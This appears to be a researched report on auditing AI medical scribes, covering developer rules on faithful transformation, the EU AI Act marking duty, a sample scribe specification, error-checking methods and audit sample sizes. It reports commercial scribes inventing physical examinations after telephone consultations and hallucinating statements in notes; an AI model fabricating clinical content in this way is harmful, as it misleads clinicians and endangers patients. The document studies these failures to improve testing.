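OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model that translates, reformats or otherwise transforms text should change only what the user or developer asked it to change. If someone asks for type annotations on code that contains a bug, the model should leave the bug alone and, in a chat, mention it separately. The faithful summary of the leaflet on babies' sleep, followed by a separate warning, has the same structure.

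Under this rule, a request for a clean transcript lets the model remove only the patient's second "I" and the "well". Summaries are harder, because someone who asks for one wants the model to leave things out but rarely says which. OpenAI's honesty rule helps a little, because it forbids deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", as "most days" would. But a model that drops the phrase because "stopped in March" is more common in medical notes hasn't deliberately withheld anything.

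OpenAI also gives an example of unclear input, in which a user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the drug, and it breaks the rules if it guesses that the pill looks like ibuprofen. But a scribe that sends its notes straight to a patient-record system has nobody to ask, and OpenAI wants the model to transform its input without comment when software will process the output. A vendor that wants the scribe to report unclear speech therefore has to provide a place for it in the note.

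Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats fidelity mainly as a matter of honesty. Claude should not create false impressions through means such as "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis", and Anthropic specifically includes summaries among the things that should not be deceptive. Claude should also avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. But a summary of what a patient said should convey the patient's confidence rather than the model's. A model could be certain that it heard "well, most days" and still need to record it as a hesitant estimate.

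Anthropic accepts that Claude can answer within a framework without endorsing it, for example by explaining what a tarot card means. By the same reasoning, Claude could report the leaflet's advice without vouching for it, although Anthropic wants more care where someone could come to harm. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so. It can therefore refuse, which is roughly what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on safety topics in the FaithGap tests, but it can't silently reverse the advice.

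Companies that build products on these models can change some of the rules. Developers can give explicit instructions that override OpenAI's default rules on honesty and on transforming text. Anthropic lets companies limit what Claude discusses, but doesn't let them make it give users false information that could deceive them. In either case, a scribe's fidelity depends heavily on the vendor's instructions, which doctors and patients usually can't see.

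OpenAI revised its document again in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The announcement doesn't mention the rule on transforming text. These rules describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models did not yet fully follow its rules.

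### What counts as a substantial change?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output showing that it was artificially generated or manipulated. The duty covers text, audio, images and video, as the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki explains. It doesn't apply where a system assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

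An amending law called the AI Omnibus extended the deadline for complying with Article 50(2) of the Act to 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), by Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Act's transparency obligations.

A code of practice, published in final form on 10 June, explains how to comply. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and the EU has formally found it adequate. Tech Policy Press notes that it doesn't prescribe a single marking technique and several points still need clarification.

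The word "substantially" is one that matters for records. It could refer to how much of the input the system changes or to how much the meaning changes, and the two can give opposite answers:

| What the system does | Amount changed | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the second "I" and the "well" | Two words | None for most purposes |
| Removes "most days" | Two words | A partial stop becomes a complete one |
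| Reduces a ten-minute consultation to one faithful line | Almost everything | Small, if the line has what the reader needs |
| Sharpens a smudge on a packet into "20 mg" | A few pixels | A doubtful dose becomes a definite one |

The second and fourth changes shouldn't be exempt just because they are small, since the exemption mentions meaning as well as the input itself. The third is less certain, because a summary that suits a receptionist may remove everything a prescriber needs, and the Act doesn't specify which reader's needs count.

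The exemption is also unclear for a system that usually preserves the meaning. Suppose a transcription product does so in 99 recordings out of 100 and invents a sentence in the other. The vendor can't tell in advance which transcript will be wrong, so it can't mark only that one. If it treats the whole product as exempt, the invented sentence is unmarked, and if it marks every transcript, the mark doesn't distinguish the bad one from the good ones.

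According to Freshfields, another law firm, the first draft of the code would have made people who publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts classify them as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final version moved away from this finer distinction. Even those labels would have described only how much AI contributed, and an AI-assisted note can be less faithful than a fully generated one.

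Article 50(2) could still encourage better testing. A vendor that relies on the exemption is in effect claiming that its product preserves the meaning of what it processes, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence.

### A specification for a medical note-taker

A buyer can specify much more than the developers or the EU have. The sample clauses below are for a scribe that drafts notes for a general practice. The last column gives the older practice each one is based on.

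| Clause | Requirement | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The note tells the next clinician what the patient reported, what the clinician found and what they decided. It includes anything that could change a diagnosis, a prescription or urgent follow-up. | Courts, which let the other side add whatever fairness requires to a partial quotation |
| Permitted changes | The scribe may remove fillers and immediate repeats, group statements by topic, leave out small talk and replace everyday words with medical terms that mean the same. | The press, which lists permitted edits |
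| Forbidden changes | The scribe may not add a reason, finding or examination that nobody mentioned, change a name, number or negative, make a statement more or less certain, or record a withdrawn plan as carried out. Any correction goes on a separate, labelled line. | The press, which bans additions, and courts, which ask whether a change alters the meaning |
| Unclear speech | The scribe writes "unclear", gives the time in the recording and lists the plausible readings. It doesn't choose the more usual phrase. | Courts, which can give jurors two competing transcripts |
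| Disclosure | The note names the product and its exact version, links each statement to the recording and shows what the clinician changed. | Provenance standards such as C2PA |
| Retention | The clinic keeps the recording and the first draft for 90 days after the patient receives the note, or until any dispute ends. The patient can listen to the recording. | Courts, which under Rule 1006 let the other side examine the originals behind a summary |

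A scribe that followed this specification would record the tablets conversation as "Patient reports missing the tablets on most days since March", with a link to the five seconds of audio. If a door had slammed over the key words, the scribe would write "Patient reports stopping the tablets (unclear: 'most days' or 'in March')", which is ugly but lets the doctor see what to ask next.

The specification bans invented examinations because commercial scribes have produced them. In their audit of three such scribes, Fox and colleagues found that two wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical examination section that described the rash. A template with a heading for examination findings might encourage this, so the specification should also let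 the scribe leave a heading empty.

Auditors still need judgement to decide whether a change is permitted. Replacing "water tablets" with "diuretic" keeps the meaning, but replacing "tightness in my chest" with "angina" adds a diagnosis. Many cases fall in between, and how auditors treat them greatly affects the results. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a vendor's research team in which the share of content flagged as unsupported changed almost fourfold, depending on whether reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. Under the sample specification, an inference belongs in the note only if the clinician made it aloud. A hospital could choose a looser rule, but it should set the rule before it starts counting errors.

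### Checking each claim, and finding what is missing

Auditors often begin by splitting a note into separate claims and looking for support for each one in the source. For example, "Patient reports missing the tablets on most days since March because of nausea" contains a frequency, a date and a reason, and the source might support the first two but not the reason.

Software can check summaries against patients' records fairly well. In a 2026 benchmark by Chung and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, the best AI checker had access to the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

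That figure is less reassuring when errors are rare. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. A checker that approved every sentence would have agreed with the doctors 98.5% of the time without catching any hallucinations.

Suppose instead that a checker is right 93.2% of the time about faithful and unfaithful sentences alike. In 10,000 sentences with the same error rate, it would catch 137 of the 147 hallucinations but also flag 670 faithful sentences. Only about one warning in six would be correct, and a doctor who received them all would soon stop reading them. Developers should therefore report separately how many errors a checker catches and how many of its warnings are false.

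Automated reviewers and people can also disagree widely about whole notes. One vendor compared AI notes with clinicians' own notes for 385 consultations. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have flagged things that didn't matter, the clinicians may have missed real errors, or both.

Checking the claims in a note has two more weaknesses. If the checker compares the note with the scribe's own transcript, a sentence that the speech recogniser invented will count as supported, so the auditor needs the audio or an independent transcript. The check also misses omissions, because it covers only claims that appear in the note. "Patient reports missing tablets" passes even if the note leaves out something important the patient said about it.

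To find omissions, an auditor has to start from the recording and list the facts that matter before reading the note. In the study by the 50 doctors, 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the notes should have included but didn't. The auditor can test a checker by deleting a fact from a complete note and seeing whether the checker detects the omission. Fox and colleagues built a set of such notes, with missing facts at three levels of importance.

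This method can't find an omission that the auditor also left off the list, and people need a written rubric to agree on what belongs there. Software can also misclassify omissions as inventions. In a test by the UK's medicines regulator, an AI judge of radiology reports treated missing findings as unsupported content, whereas radiologists distinguished the two.

### Changing one detail at a time

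Pairs of sources that differ in one respect can reveal a systematic bias. An actor could record the tablets consultation twice, once with "most days" and once with "completely". If the scribe writes "Patient stopped the medication" both times, it hasn't preserved the difference. To test whether a scribe writes what the doctor expects, the auditor could also generate two notes from the same recording, adding the doctor's remark "I think this patient has come off the drug" to the instructions for only one.

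The same approach can compare a scribe's accuracy across speakers. Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn* reports that the speech recognition behind AI scribes is less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. If people with different accents or speech disorders read the same script, any consistent difference between the resulting notes probably comes from the scribe.

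Paired tests find only the differences that someone thought to test. They also use scripted material, and people speak more clearly from a script than when they are in pain. The tests are good for finding out why errors occur, but they can't measure the error rate in an ordinary clinic.

### The same notes under two standards

An auditor can also have people or models judge the whole note against its source, but the result depends greatly on what the judges count as an error.

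Fox and colleagues measured this effect by running 142 consultations through the three scribes, which produced 565 notes, and having Claude Opus 5 search the notes for errors. It proposed 13,678, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and GPT-5.4 settled most disagreements. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

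The researchers then replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones for a fifth of the notes, keeping the model and evidence the same. The share of proposed errors that the reviewer upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of these notes contained an error.

Clinicians mostly supported the strict count. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the physician also thought nine important findings the panel had rejected were real, so the strict standard probably misses some errors. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, which evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in how such audits are done. The team has released its findings and prompts, so others can repeat the work.

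Human judges are inconsistent too. Hospitals often use a questionnaire called PDQI-9 to score the quality of notes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Raters should agree more on narrow questions such as "Did the patient say this?" than on a general score.

An audit should also include notes that people wrote, because doctors make errors too. In one vendor's study, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. Without the second figure, a buyer might assume that physicians' notes are free of errors.

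### How many notes does an audit need?

If a share p of a scribe's notes contain an invention, and each note is an independent draw, then:

chance that n notes contain no invention = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of notes contain an invention, an auditor who checks two test conversations will miss the problem 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one invention, the auditor needs to check 299 notes, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05.

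| Notes that contain an invention | Chance that two notes miss it | Notes needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 59 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2,995 |

Ontario tested each AI scribe on two conversations, which can expose a very bad product but are too few to show that one is good. If neither note contains an error, the auditor can be 95% confident only that no more than about 78% of the product's notes contain errors. With 299 error-free notes, that limit falls to 1%.

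The figures in the table are correct only if the reviewer catches every invention. A reviewer who catches half of them would need 598 notes for the same chance of finding one. The notes also have to be a random sample of those the audit is meant to cover, because 300 consultations by one softly spoken doctor in a quiet room are weak evidence of how the system performs in a busy clinic.

Finding an error is easier than measuring how often errors occur. If an auditor finds three inventions in 299 notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A buyer comparing two products would need about 2,300 notes from each to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

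Random samples also contain few patients from small groups. If one patient in 50 has a speech disorder, a sample of 299 will include about six patients with one, too few to detect any but a very high error rate. The auditor has to recruit extra patients from these groups and report their results separately.

### Auditing scribes after release

Allison Koenecke, who led the study of Whisper's inventions for people with aphasia, has proposed a way to organise this work. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue for auditing medical scribes after release, much as makers of medical devices must keep looking for problems once a device is on sale. Their proposal has three parts:

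- collect medical speech from people who represent real patients and clinicians, including people with speech disorders or psychiatric illness
- measure more than word error rate, which weights every word equally
- study what clinicians and patients need from a scribe, and design it accordingly.

The third part is easy to overlook, but the other two depend on it. An auditor can't decide which omissions count until somebody has asked the people who use the notes. Patients may give different answers from doctors, because a sentence such as "admits neglecting the tablets" affects the patient long after the doctor has forgotten it.

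The proposal is a framework, so no results yet show how many errors it would catch. It also needs someone to enforce it. Columbia Nursing explains that vendors in the United States often present scribes as administrative tools, which can avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals could fill part of this gap by writing audits into their contracts.

Complaints are easier to collect as evidence. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines feedback from people using a scribe in a large US hospital system. This feedback comes from real consultations, whereas most earlier research used simulated ones. But a doctor who didn't notice that "most days" was missing can't report it. The number of complaints also depends on how carefully people check, so a clinic with many complaints may have a worse scribe or more attentive doctors. Patients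 might catch different errors if they received the note and could play the recording.

Audits after release also have to follow errors into later documents. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe how an AI system that summarises a patient's earlier notes can treat an error in one of them as confirmed history. If the first note contains the incorrect statement "Patient stopped the medication in March", a later summary that repeats it is faithful to its source and will pass every check described above. To find the mistake, someone has to go back to the first recording.

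Products can change unnoticed between audits. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes, so their results apply to notes from June and August 2026 rather than to a named version. The sample specification therefore requires a version number. A vendor that replaces its model should expect the buyer to repeat the tests.

### Recordings, privacy and doctors' time

Most of these checks need the recording, and keeping it puts patients' privacy at risk. *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a newsletter critical of AI, recommends that patients refuse to let doctors use AI scribes. It points out that the recordings go to another company, and that the transcripts remain sensitive even if the company soon deletes the audio. Deleting the audio quickly therefore solves only part of the privacy problem, and it removes the best evidence of what the patient said.

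Keeping recordings longer lets a clinic check older records but exposes more recordings to theft. A clinic that records 100 consultations every weekday and deletes each after 90 days holds about 6,400 recordings at a time. If it kept them for ten years, it would hold 260,000, and a single theft could expose all of them. But an error in a patient's file may do no harm until a doctor relies on it two years later, and by then a clinic with a 90-day limit would have deleted the recording needed to check it.

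A clinic could keep only the passages behind statements about drugs and allergies. That would help with disputes over a dose, but nobody could use those passages to find something the note had left out. The clinic could also give patients their own copies and delete its own, though some patients would lose them and others share a phone with someone they fear.

A small random sample is enough for an audit, and the clinic can ask the sampled patients for permission to keep their audio longer. The patients who refuse may be the ones who discussed addiction, abuse or mental illness, so the audit could miss errors in the most sensitive notes. If a patient doesn't mention drinking because a device is recording, even a faithful note will lack information the doctor needs.

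Checking also uses up the time that scribes are supposed to save. Suppose a doctor sees 120 patients a week and a scribe saves six hours, in the middle of the range that Ontario's minister gave. That is three minutes per patient. Replaying a ten-minute consultation would take more than three times as long. At the other extreme, the National Academies slides describe a hypothetical doctor who signs each note in five seconds. That doctor would spend ten minutes a week on checking and catch very little.

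With links to the recording, a doctor could spend 45 seconds on each note checking the drugs, doses and allergies. That would take an hour and a half a week and leave four and a half hours of the time saved. These are sensible things to check, since Fox and colleagues found errors concentrated in areas that included medication and allergy information. The check wouldn't catch most omissions, or a rash described after a telephone call.

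Those need an auditor who listens to whole consultations. At 15 minutes each, 299 notes would take about 75 hours. That is too much for one clinic to repeat whenever a vendor updates its model, but if 1,000 doctors use the same product and share the results, the time comes to less than five minutes per doctor.
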